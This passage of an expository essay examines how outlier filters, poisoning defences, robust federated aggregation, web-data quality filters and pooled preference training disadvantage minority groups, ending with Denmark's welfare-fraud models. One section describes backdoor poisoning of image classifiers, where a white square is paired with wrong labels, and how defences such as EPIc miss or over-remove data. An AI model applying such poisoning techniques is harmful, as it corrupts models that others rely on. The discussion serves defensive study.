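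Leaving out some badly fitted examples can help the worst-served group, but the amount matters. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO left out 0.5% of examples, and it fell when the researchers increased that share much further. The smallest of the 16 groups made up about 0.8% of the data, so the fall may have come from discarding its members, although the researchers did not check this. They also used group labels to choose the final model, which a company using DORO because it has no such labels could not do.

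### A defence against planted examples

A poisoning defence removes or weakens training examples suspected of being planted to corrupt a model. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a dataset contains both planted examples and a genuine minority.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training photographs of land birds and waterbirds, most of them in front of a matching background. Waterbirds against a land background make up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 60 images. They matter because the model can learn from them that a bird in front of trees isn't always a land bird. The researchers also used CelebA, where blond men make up 0.9% of the photographs. In the main experiments, they planted examples amounting to 1% or 2% of the training set. Some carried a backdoor, a small white square paired with a wrong label, which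 teaches the model to misclassify any image with that square.

The researchers first tested methods that try to help minorities. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, boosted 95% of the waterbirds on land and 98% of the backdoor images, but only 5% of the majority groups. On CelebA, the backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from boosting backdoor images.

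They also proved a result that helps explain this. Suppose a model gives the correct label an average probability of 95% on its easiest group. If an attacker copies images from that group and swaps their labels, the model gives the swapped labels only 5% on average. As long as the planted images are too few for the model to learn them, no genuine group will have an average that low. So if losses don't vary much within each group, any loss threshold that catches the minority will usually catch the planted images too.

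Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that methods based on loss cannot separate planted images from rare but correct ones. That is right for methods that boost high-loss examples, but a filter that deleted only the very highest losses would remove planted images first. The engineer would still need to know how many planted images there were, and if the attacker used a different method, the planted images might not have the highest losses.

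The defence they tested, EPIc, instead uses gradients, which describe how the model would have to change to fit each example better. EPIc repeatedly deletes examples whose gradients are far from the others. It eventually deleted nearly all the planted images. It deleted most images of the smallest group at a similar rate, but a far smaller share of the majority groups. Images of land birds on water, which made up 3.8% of Waterbirds, fell in between.

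To measure the harm, the researchers compared EPIc with a version that they prevented from deleting minority images.

| Data and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minority protected | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIc | Overall accuracy, minority protected | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
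| Waterbirds, attack on chosen images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| A tenth of CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice the difference between deleting the minority images and keeping them. Deleting them also added almost no security, since attacks failed about as often when EPIc kept them. But an engineer can't run the version that keeps them without knowing which unusual images are genuine.

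The size of the harm is less certain than the table suggests. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the differences on Waterbirds are about as large as the variation between runs. The largest drop, 14 percentage points, was on a random tenth of CelebA. On the full dataset the drop was only about 2 points, from 45.9% to 43.6%. Both columns show versions of EPIc, so the table doesn't show whether the minority would have been better off with no defence.

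The researchers then tried to get both benefits by stopping Just Train Twice from boosting any image that EPIc flagged as suspicious. To bring the backdoor's success rate below 1%, they had to give up more than 35 percentage points of worst-group accuracy.

Other filters delete genuine data even when nobody has attacked. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-caption pairs that removed 5% to 10% of the data from single-source datasets with no planted examples, and 20% when the data came from several sources. How much genuine data a filter removes can depend heavily on the trusted examples it uses for reference. With equal numbers of trusted images from each class, the filter in *SAGE* (2026) wrongly removed about 200 clean images instead of 1,500 or more.

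### When a server combines updates from different places

In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. For example, each hospital in a group trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new version of the model and sends it back to the hospitals. A faulty or malicious participant could send anything, so engineers have developed ways of combining updates that limit the influence of any that are very different from the rest.

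Suppose five clinics send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.2 for one of the model's parameters, and the last comes from a clinic for people who stammer. The mean is 0.4. A server could instead take the median, 0.2, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, giving about 0.23. A method called Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, also 0.2 here. If an attacker sent 120 in place of 1.2, the mean would jump to about 24 and the other three results would stay the same. These methods are designed to resist such attacks, but they also mean that the model learns almost nothing from how the speech clinic's patients differ from the others.

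Such differences between participants make honest updates hard to tell from corrupted ones, as Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*. Their method adjusts each participant's weight during training and outperformed existing defences when participants' data differed widely. But because it sets the weights to reduce the weighted sum of the participants' losses, it could still give little weight to a clinic whose patients the model fits badly.

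Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the price of caution. Suppose the server has *n* participants, of whom *f* are corrupt, and it uses a method that can tolerate up to *g* corrupt ones. If *g* is at least as large as *f*, the worst-case squared error of the combined update is at least

$$\frac{g}{n-f-g} \times \text{(average squared distance of honest updates from their mean)}$$

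With ten honest participants and no attacker, the fraction is 1/9 if the server prepares for one corrupt participant and 4/6, six times as large, if it prepares for four. Because of the second factor, the precaution can cause more error when the honest participants differ more. But preparing for too few attackers is also dangerous, because the error can then be arbitrarily large.

In experiments, poisoning defences can greatly reduce accuracy for minorities. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 participants, ten of whom sent updates in each round, and compared several defences with plain averaging. The median reduced worst-group accuracy by 24 percentage points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The trimmed mean reduced worst-group accuracy by 46 points and overall accuracy by 11. SparseFed, a defence that keeps only a small share of the parameter changes, reduced worst-group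 accuracy by between 43 and 55 points, with the largest loss when only a tenth of participants had any minority examples. SparseFed's results varied greatly from run to run, so its exact figures are unreliable. Still, every defence reduced worst-group accuracy far more than overall accuracy.

Results from real hospital data are more mixed. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested these methods on three medical datasets, each divided by hospital or region. In the heart disease data, the smallest of four hospitals, with 30 training patients, sent the most unusual updates, and every applicable defence reduced its influence. When each hospital was given an equal vote, its influence fell to between half and two-thirds of an equal share. In the skin image data, the largest of six centres sent the most unusual updates. Median-based defences cut that centre's influence by more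 than half and increased the influence of the smallest centre, whose accuracy rose from 77% to 91% under one of them. These defences therefore penalise participants that are unusual, whether or not they are small.

Servers often weight hospitals by their number of patients, which can leave the small ones with no influence on the model. A weighted median is the value at which the running total of weights passes one half, once the values are sorted. The largest skin centre held 53% of the training images, so its update became the median for every parameter and the other five centres had practically no influence. At the second-largest centre, accuracy was 43% under the weighted median, compared with 74% under a weighted average.

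Malkani also found that the defences had benefits. When one skin centre sent corrupted updates, plain averaging lost 9.4 points of accuracy on average, and the robust methods lost 2.2 to 5.5. With four heart hospitals and no attack, a method that shortens unusually large updates raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 67% to 71%. But in one attack, where a corrupt heart hospital kept its updates within the normal range, the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median and almost nothing under plain averaging.

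A defence can be especially valuable when the attack harms rare cases. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured how well a model detected a rare class, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of rare cases found with the share of alarms that were correct. The score was 0.72 without an attack, 0.03 under attack with no defence, and 0.39 under attack with a robust method. Dropping a defence to protect minorities may therefore leave them worse off.

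### Why a model may have to memorise rare cases

These methods all have trouble with examples that resemble few others. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a theoretical reason to expect this. He defined how far a model memorises example *i* by comparing two versions, one trained with that example and one without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i)$$

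If the company leaves one fluent speaker out of its training data, the model can still score that person correctly by learning from all the others, so the difference in its accuracy on that person is close to zero. If the company leaves out the only recording with a certain pattern of stammering, the model may score that speaker incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right, and the difference may be close to one.

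Suppose that pattern appears once among 10,000 training recordings. If about one applicant in 10,000 has it, the company will probably see it again, and the model should memorise the recording. If only one applicant in ten million has it and it turned up by luck, memorising the recording is almost useless. A single recording isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so the model has to memorise the useless examples to avoid missing the useful ones.

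Feldman showed that this matters when a large share of cases belongs to rare types, as is common in collections of images and text. His bound on a model's expected error is

$$\text{error} \geq \text{lowest possible error} + \tau \times (\text{expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong})$$

Here a one-off example is the only one of its type in the training data, and *τ* is the average frequency of types that appear exactly once. He calculated how much error a model adds by not fitting one-offs, using 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are one-offs. With ten equally common labels, a model that fails to fit the one-offs has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible rate of about 15%. He assumed that the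 model can't predict the label of a rare example from the rest of the data.

The same reasoning can apply to wrong labels. If a fluent speaker's recording is mislabelled, the other recordings reveal the error, and memorising the label does harm. A one-off recording has nothing to be compared with, so its label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any alternative. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. This reasoning also explains why limiting memorisation harms rare groups more than common ones. The model can learn about each member of a common group from the others, but it can't do this for rare groups.

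*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, after earlier work on images. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites both the image and language results as support but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

A recent experiment supports that caution. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image a random extra label unrelated to its content. A network can predict these labels only if it retains details of individual images, so the researchers could reduce memorisation by penalising correct predictions. The penalty raised accuracy on new images by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, but lowered it on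 CIFAR-100, a smaller set. The researchers suggest that memorisation helps when the training data contain too few examples of some kinds of cases, which fits Feldman's theory. But the two tests used different types of network, so the comparison alone cannot confirm that explanation.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model that has memorised two rare features separately can sometimes handle an example that combines them, even if it has never seen the combination. If so, deleting the data of someone with one rare characteristic could also harm people who have that characteristic and another. So far the evidence is theoretical, apart from some small experiments.

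### A privacy filter that removes what models memorise

Memorisation also creates a privacy risk, because it can let an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) developed a defence that scores each example during training for signs of memorisation, such as an unusual gradient, and removes the highest-scoring ones.

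The researchers tested the filter's effect on minorities with ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue. The minorities are the blue even digits and the red odd digits. They varied the size of the majority and recorded what the filter removed.

| Majority's share of each class | Majority images removed | Minority images removed |
|---|---|---|
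| 99.5% | about 1% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.3% to 0.6% | 21% to 28% |
| 90% | 0.5% to 0.8% | 9% to 12% |
| 75% | 0.8% to 1.1% | 3% to 4% |

Multiplying these rates by the size of each group shows that the filter removed about 1.6% of all images in each of these versions. It acted as if it had a fixed quota and took minority images first. When the minority was only 0.5% of the data, the filter removed all of it and some of the majority.

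Modi and colleagues call the bias towards removing minorities "in some sense definitional", because any defence against this kind of privacy attack has to counteract memorisation, and models memorise minority examples more. To check this, they switched off the defence and tested how easily an attacker could detect a single planted record when the majority share was 75%. For a minority record, some results of the attacker's test were at least three times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not, compared with a difference of only about 4% for a majority record.

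The argument gives a reason why such a filter removes minority examples first, but no reason why it should remove 1.6% of the data. The researchers describe the effect on minorities as mild when the filter removes few examples or the minority is large enough. A company could also collect more recordings from people who stammer. Each recording would then resemble more of the others, so the model would be less likely to memorise it and the filter less likely to remove it.

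## Whose text, images and judgments are left out when AI models are trained?

The filters described so far score an example by how a model responds to it during training. Developers of large AI models also filter much earlier, when they choose which web pages and images to train on, and this can exclude people by deleting what they have written. Once a language model can write fluently, developers ask people to compare its answers and train it to give the kind of answer they choose. This can exclude some people by treating what they want as a mistake.

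### How a quality filter scores a page

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers often train a small classifier to sort them. They give it a reference collection that they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and a random sample of web pages, and it learns to tell the two apart. If both sets are the same size, the ideal score for a page *x* is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

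Here *p*_ref and *p*_web are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference collection and on the web. A kind of page that is four times as common in the reference collection as on the web scores 0.8, and one that is a ninth as common scores 0.1. The developers keep the pages that score above a threshold. A clear and accurate page can therefore be discarded because little in the reference collection resembles it.

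The choice of reference collection can have odd effects. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines a classifier trained with questions and answers as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. The classifier may have learned to mark down news articles simply because they are not in question-and-answer form.

Other classifiers are trained to predict a language model's ratings. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, developers had a language model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model on the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while trying to keep the information the same. Roughly 5% to 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted. The rewriting may also have changed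 some of the content, but the result suggests that style alone can keep an author's writing out of a training set.

Filters for captioned images often use CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(\text{image}, \text{caption}) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

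A high CLIP score should mean that the caption describes the image. But the score also depends on CLIP's own training data, so an accurate caption in a language that was rare in that data may score badly.

### Whom the filters remove

DataComp is a public collection of captioned images for training AI models, and its developers' standard CLIP filter keeps the highest-scoring 30% of image-caption pairs. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran this filter on 12.8 million pairs. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "transgender" and "bisexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions passed 48% of the time, more often than captions in any other common language. Images from non-Western websites generally did worse than images from Western ones.

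Hong and colleagues also used face-analysis software to estimate the gender and age of people in 11,000 images that each showed one face. The software classed 42% more images as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already scarce lost a larger share of its images. Images of women over 20 passed the filter less often than those of men the same age, while images of girls passed more often than those of boys. Scarcer groups did not always lose a larger share, however, and in a separate analysis by race, images classed as Black or Latino passed more often than those classed as white, which were the most common.

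The software's guesses may be wrong, and CLIP's output may have depended on something other than the people, such as better captions on the websites that some groups' images come from. The resulting dataset is unbalanced either way, but the remedy depends on the cause.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters for training text on 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. One was a copy of the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Using it to delete the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites, and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would retain 38% of the pages from news correspondents' websites. Across the quality classifiers, pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

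One filter meant only to select English pages was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. The researchers found that such filters sometimes misclassified the names of people, places and products as foreign text, and that other pages did mix languages. Individuals' pages survived filtering more often than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and its pages' scores. However, a later review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

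Developers also use filters to remove hateful or sexual text, and these can affect different people. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) identified about 128,000 mentions of named people in each of five samples of web text and measured how many each filter would remove. It grouped people by gender and by whether they came from Western or formerly colonised populations. The table shows results for five of the seven filters.

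| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hate speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resemblance to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and the hate speech classifier removed women more often than men from the same populations, while the quality filters removed men more often. Since the quality filters removed much more text, a developer who used both kinds of filter could end up with a larger share of women than in the original data. An audit of only the word lists and the classifier would have suggested that the share of women had fallen.

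A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), found large differences for other groups. It tested four training-data filters and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful text when an AI system is in use. One filter, a list of sexual words, flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people more often. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged them slightly less often because it contains no words specific to transgender people.

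These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they greatly overstate how often the filters remove such sentences from the web. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many of the 500 because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so this figure is not an estimate of the filters' overall error rate.

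In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They estimate that it appears in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered dataset and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the variety associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference, although Wikipedia is mostly written in the latter variety.

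To find these texts, the researchers used another classifier and kept only those it rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language. When native speakers checked texts with such ratings in a different dataset, they found features of the language in fewer than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, which a quality filter might reasonably reject. The audit may therefore have partly measured how filters treat lists.

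### Kneeling workers and misleading labels

*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Chandra Sekar and Vemula, September 2026), a study of robots on solar construction sites, shows how badly such labels can mislead. The researchers wanted the robots to recognise workers who are kneeling, squatting or bent over ("low poses"). Their software finds people in images, estimates where their joints are, and discards anyone whose joint positions are too uncertain. Of the 3,762 bodies it kept, only 84 (about 2%) were in low poses. The cameras may have seldom recorded kneeling workers, or the filter may have been discarding them.

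The simplest test used the software's own pose labels for the people it discarded. By those labels, low poses passed the filter about a third as often as other poses. But the labels were based on the same uncertain joint positions that had caused the rejections. If the software misplaces a standing worker's knees and hips, it may label the worker as kneeling.

The researchers checked this by adding similar errors to trusted joint positions. The software then applied the low-pose label about as often as it had to the discarded people. Labelling errors alone could therefore have produced the apparent bias, so the researchers excluded this result from their evidence.

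They then looked for low poses in four other ways. The table shows the pass rate for low poses divided by the pass rate for other poses, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

| How the researchers identified low poses | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|
| Width of the box around the person, relative to its height | 0.26 |
| Vertical span of the estimated skeleton | 0.43 to 0.47 |
| Estimated joints, corrected for camera tilt using the scene | 0.66 |
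| Appearance of the person in the image | 0.50 |

All four methods suggest that the filter discards low poses more often, though they disagree about how much. The methods also have weaknesses. For example, a wide box may also mean that something is hiding the worker's legs. The most direct test would be to check the discarded images by hand, which nobody has done yet.

The robots need to locate a person even if they cannot detect how the person's knees are bent. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose keeping an image in the person detector's training data whenever the box around the person is correct, and applying the stricter standard only to the pose data. They have not yet tested whether this improves detection.

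### One reward for raters who disagree

After a language model has learned from filtered text, developers commonly train it on human preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

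$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard version of this preference model assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences.

Suppose that nine in ten raters prefer A and choose it with probability 0.9. The other one in ten prefer B and choose it with probability 0.9. If every rater makes one comparison, A wins with probability

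$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this average the pooled win probability. Training fits the reward difference to it, which gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5$$

Separate reward models would score A about 2.2 higher than B for the majority and about 2.2 lower for the minority. The pooled model scores A 1.5 higher for everyone, so a language model trained on it will learn to give A to people who want B.

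B wins 18 of every 100 comparisons. Nine of these wins come from members of the majority, who sometimes choose inconsistently, and nine come from members of the minority choosing what they prefer. The pooled labels look the same in both cases.

A developer who regards all 18 as errors might try to remove them. Under the fitted model, the loss is about 1.7 on each comparison that B won and 0.2 on each that A won, so a filter that deletes high-loss examples would remove those 18 first. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are noise. It also notes that complex or ambiguous questions produce more disagreement, so some of that 39% may come from people who understood the question and wanted something different.

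Developers can also skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says this does not solve the problem, because the method still pools the raters' choices. The survey compares pooled training to a hidden social welfare function, a rule nobody has openly chosen for weighing people's interests against one another.

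### Keeping track of who chose what

One response is to record which rater made each choice. Suppose each rater makes the same comparison several times, and earlier choices do not influence later ones. The table compares the population in the example with two others in which B also wins 18% of single comparisons.

| Population | Raters who choose B once out of one | Twice out of two | Three times out of three |
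|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A and chooses it 82% of the time | 18% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten prefer A and one in ten prefer B | 18% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 64% always choose A and 36% have no preference and guess | 18% | 9% | 4.5% |

A second comparison from each rater shows whether a real minority disagrees or everyone answers inconsistently, but only a third separates that minority from people who are guessing. Letting raters answer "no preference" could separate these two groups with fewer comparisons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, responses that a forced choice hides, or both.

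*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, a broad class of statistical methods cannot reliably estimate how much preferences vary, however much data developers collect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that developers cannot identify the types of rater in a mixed population from pairwise choices alone. They need rankings of three or more answers, because each ranking combines several judgments by one person.

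Recording raters' identities makes more work for them and requires the developer to store a record of each person's opinions, which may be sensitive. The developer can also misuse the information. For example, a common model gives each rater a single number for reliability and multiplies the difference in reward between two options by it. If that number cannot be negative and most raters prefer option A, the best fit for someone who consistently prefers option B is zero, so the model treats a firm minority opinion as random.

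### Several rewards, or one for the worst-off group

Developers can also fit several reward functions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between estimating which type each rater belongs to and fitting a separate reward for each type. With enough comparisons per rater, such a method could recover the rewards of 2.2 and −2.2 in the example.

The system then has to decide which reward suits a new user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer this from a few of the user's choices. In the example, a user who chooses B once has a 50% chance of belonging to the minority, which rises to 90% if they choose it again. Until the system has seen enough choices, it may serve the person badly. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a related method that adapts one model to a group from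 a few examples, which avoids the expense of a separate model for every group. But a person whose preferences match none of the groups is still an exception, and dividing raters into more groups leaves fewer in each.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why developers cannot check only the overall result. In their example, one of two equal-sized groups chooses an answer 80% of the time and the other chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%. Checking each group would reveal the mistake, but estimates for small groups are uncertain. If 1,000 people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 16 points for an evenly split group of ten among them.

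Wu and Bodhwani also warn that a model told to answer for a particular group may rely on stereotypes. Of the 70 works they reviewed on representing diverse preferences, only 29 specified both what the model should do about disagreement and whose actual preferences would define success. There is therefore little evidence that these methods help real minorities.

A third approach is to optimise for the group that the system serves worst. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies this idea to the choice of whose feedback to collect with a limited budget. It selects the set of feedback *S* that maximises

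$$\sum_i w_i \, h_\rho\big(U_i(S) + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here *U_i(S)* is the benefit to person or group *i*, *w_i* is the priority that the developer gives them, and *ε* is a small constant. The function *h* changes with *ρ*, and when *ρ* is sufficiently negative, the worst-off person or group determines the best choice. The paper proves that the priorities then have no effect on that choice. A developer who wants the strongest protection for whoever is worst off therefore cannot favour a particular group.

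Protecting the worst-served group can also make a system worse for everyone else. Suppose 90% of users prefer answer A, 10% prefer answer B, and the system cannot tell them apart. Always giving A satisfies 90% of users but nobody in the minority. Making the worst-served group as well off as possible requires giving each answer half the time, which satisfies only 50% of users in each group. If the worst-served group consists of raters who clicked at random, the developer has reduced accuracy without serving any real preference.

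### Alignment and hiring decisions

Preference training is one part of alignment, the further training that adapts a model to human norms and wishes. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (May 2026) measured how alignment affects hiring by testing 20 aligned models and 9 that had learned only from ordinary text. The models chose between invented candidates for 177 occupations, with each candidate's qualifications, gender, race and disability status stated.

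On average, the aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. The disability results varied by model, and some models favoured disabled candidates.

To isolate the effect of alignment, the researchers compared ten pairs of models that differed only in this further training. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were small. They imply that the advantage rose from about 3% to 13% for women and from about 2% to 10% for Black candidates, while the penalty for disabled candidates rose from about 3% to 8%.

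Alignment also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. Disability therefore mattered less relative to education and experience after alignment, even though the penalty for disabled candidates grew. The penalty was much larger in earlier experiments with human employers, where disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. An employer that replaced such recruiters with an aligned model might hire more disabled people, but could still be liable for the remaining gap.

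Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested with fully open training data. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety portion of its alignment data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was wider among examples about how people perceive or treat each group, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that advocated equality, it appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

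This fits the hiring results but does not show that the missing examples caused them. A direct test would be to train the same model again with more material about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks. But more material might not be enough. The researchers point out that norms about race and gender centre on equal treatment, while disabled people may also need employers to change their practices. A model could learn to ignore disability and still reject someone with a gap in their work history due to illness.

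### The case for keeping rare outputs

Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that AI safety researchers should treat the loss of diversity as a central problem. Language models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data and drop the others, and several studies cited in the paper found that alignment narrows their output further. Rios-Sialer gives three reasons to value what is rare. We can learn about the whole from unusual cases, as scientists sometimes do from outliers. Rare events can have large effects, as when an unusual road situation causes a self-driving car to crash. And some people are rare in the data because society has excluded them.

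Rios-Sialer asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a love story about a nurse. By default it wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories featured same-sex couples. The experiment used only one model and one prompt, but it shows how comparing many stories can make obvious an assumption that a reader couldn't detect from just one.

Rare outputs include mistakes and dangerous instructions, so not all of them are worth keeping. Rios-Sialer notes that a common way of making a model's output more varied adds more incoherence than novelty, and proposes that the people affected specify which differences matter. Variety alone would not help in hiring. A model that made more random decisions would sometimes choose a disabled applicant whom it now rejects, but it would not predict any more accurately whether she could do the job.

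## What happens to unusual people when deployed systems flag them?

Researchers running an experiment usually know which flagged people are innocent, but an organisation that uses a detector has to find out. Much of the harm depends on how it does so. A false alarm may delay one person at an airport by a minute and leave another without a bank account.

### Danish households that look unusual

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark (UDK), pays some pensioners and parents extra if they are single. It uses a model called Really Single to find claimants who may be living with a partner. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) describes the model from interviews and partly redacted documents. The model repeatedly splits the claimants' records, much as an isolation forest does, and picks out people whose records look very different from most others. Its inputs include the size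 of the home and the number of people living there.

The usual number of people for a home of that size therefore counts as normal. Someone who lives alone in a large house may fall outside the pattern, as may a large family in a small flat. UDK officials gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which most investigators would want to check. But a home shared by grandparents, parents and children can also look unusual, even though a widow who lives with her son's family is still single. Amnesty International cites a Danish study in which 3% of older people from the majority population lived in extended families, compared with 41% of older people from Pakistan.

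Flagged claimants go onto a list for investigation. Under UDK's guidelines, two people can count as cohabiting without being in a relationship, and there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting. An official at Dane Age, an association for older people, described letters that ask pensioners how much time they spend with someone and whether they eat together every day. Pensioners find it hard to prove that they live alone, although electricity or water records can help. If they fail, they may have to repay benefits. Danish law doesn't require the authorities to say that an algorithm selected a case, so claimants may never learn why the investigation began.

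UDK told Amnesty International that 54% of the Really Single cases its investigators opened in 2023 were legitimate. The model is therefore better than random selection, unless nearly half of all the claimants it checks receive the wrong payment. The figure doesn't show who the wrongly suspected people were, and UDK refused requests for the data that researchers would need to test for bias. The risk to multigenerational households is plausible, but nobody outside the agency can measure it. Amnesty International also insists that UDK prevent all false positives, which no investigator could promise, with or without a model. It would be more realistic to demand that UDK publish its error rates by group.

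Some flags may come from bad records. A UDK official said that the national buildings register contains many mistakes, because the details date from when a house was built unless the owner updates them. A family that added two bedrooms without updating the register could look overcrowded. As with the applicant's recording, it may not be possible to tell from the data alone which explanation is right.

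Another UDK model, Model Abroad, looks for claimants who may have left the country without telling the agency. It scores how strong each person's ties to other countries are compared with those of other claimants. UDK prioritizes investigating people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which Amnesty International calls direct discrimination. These cases are harder to check because Denmark has agreements with EEA countries that make it fairly simple to confirm where someone lives, and it may have none with other countries. That difficulty is not evidence that people with ties to those countries break the rules more often.

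UDK rejected the finding that discrimination is built into its models, without explaining why. It also said its controls are proportionate, have a clearly defined purpose and comply with Danish and EU law.

### Body scanners with a male and a female setting

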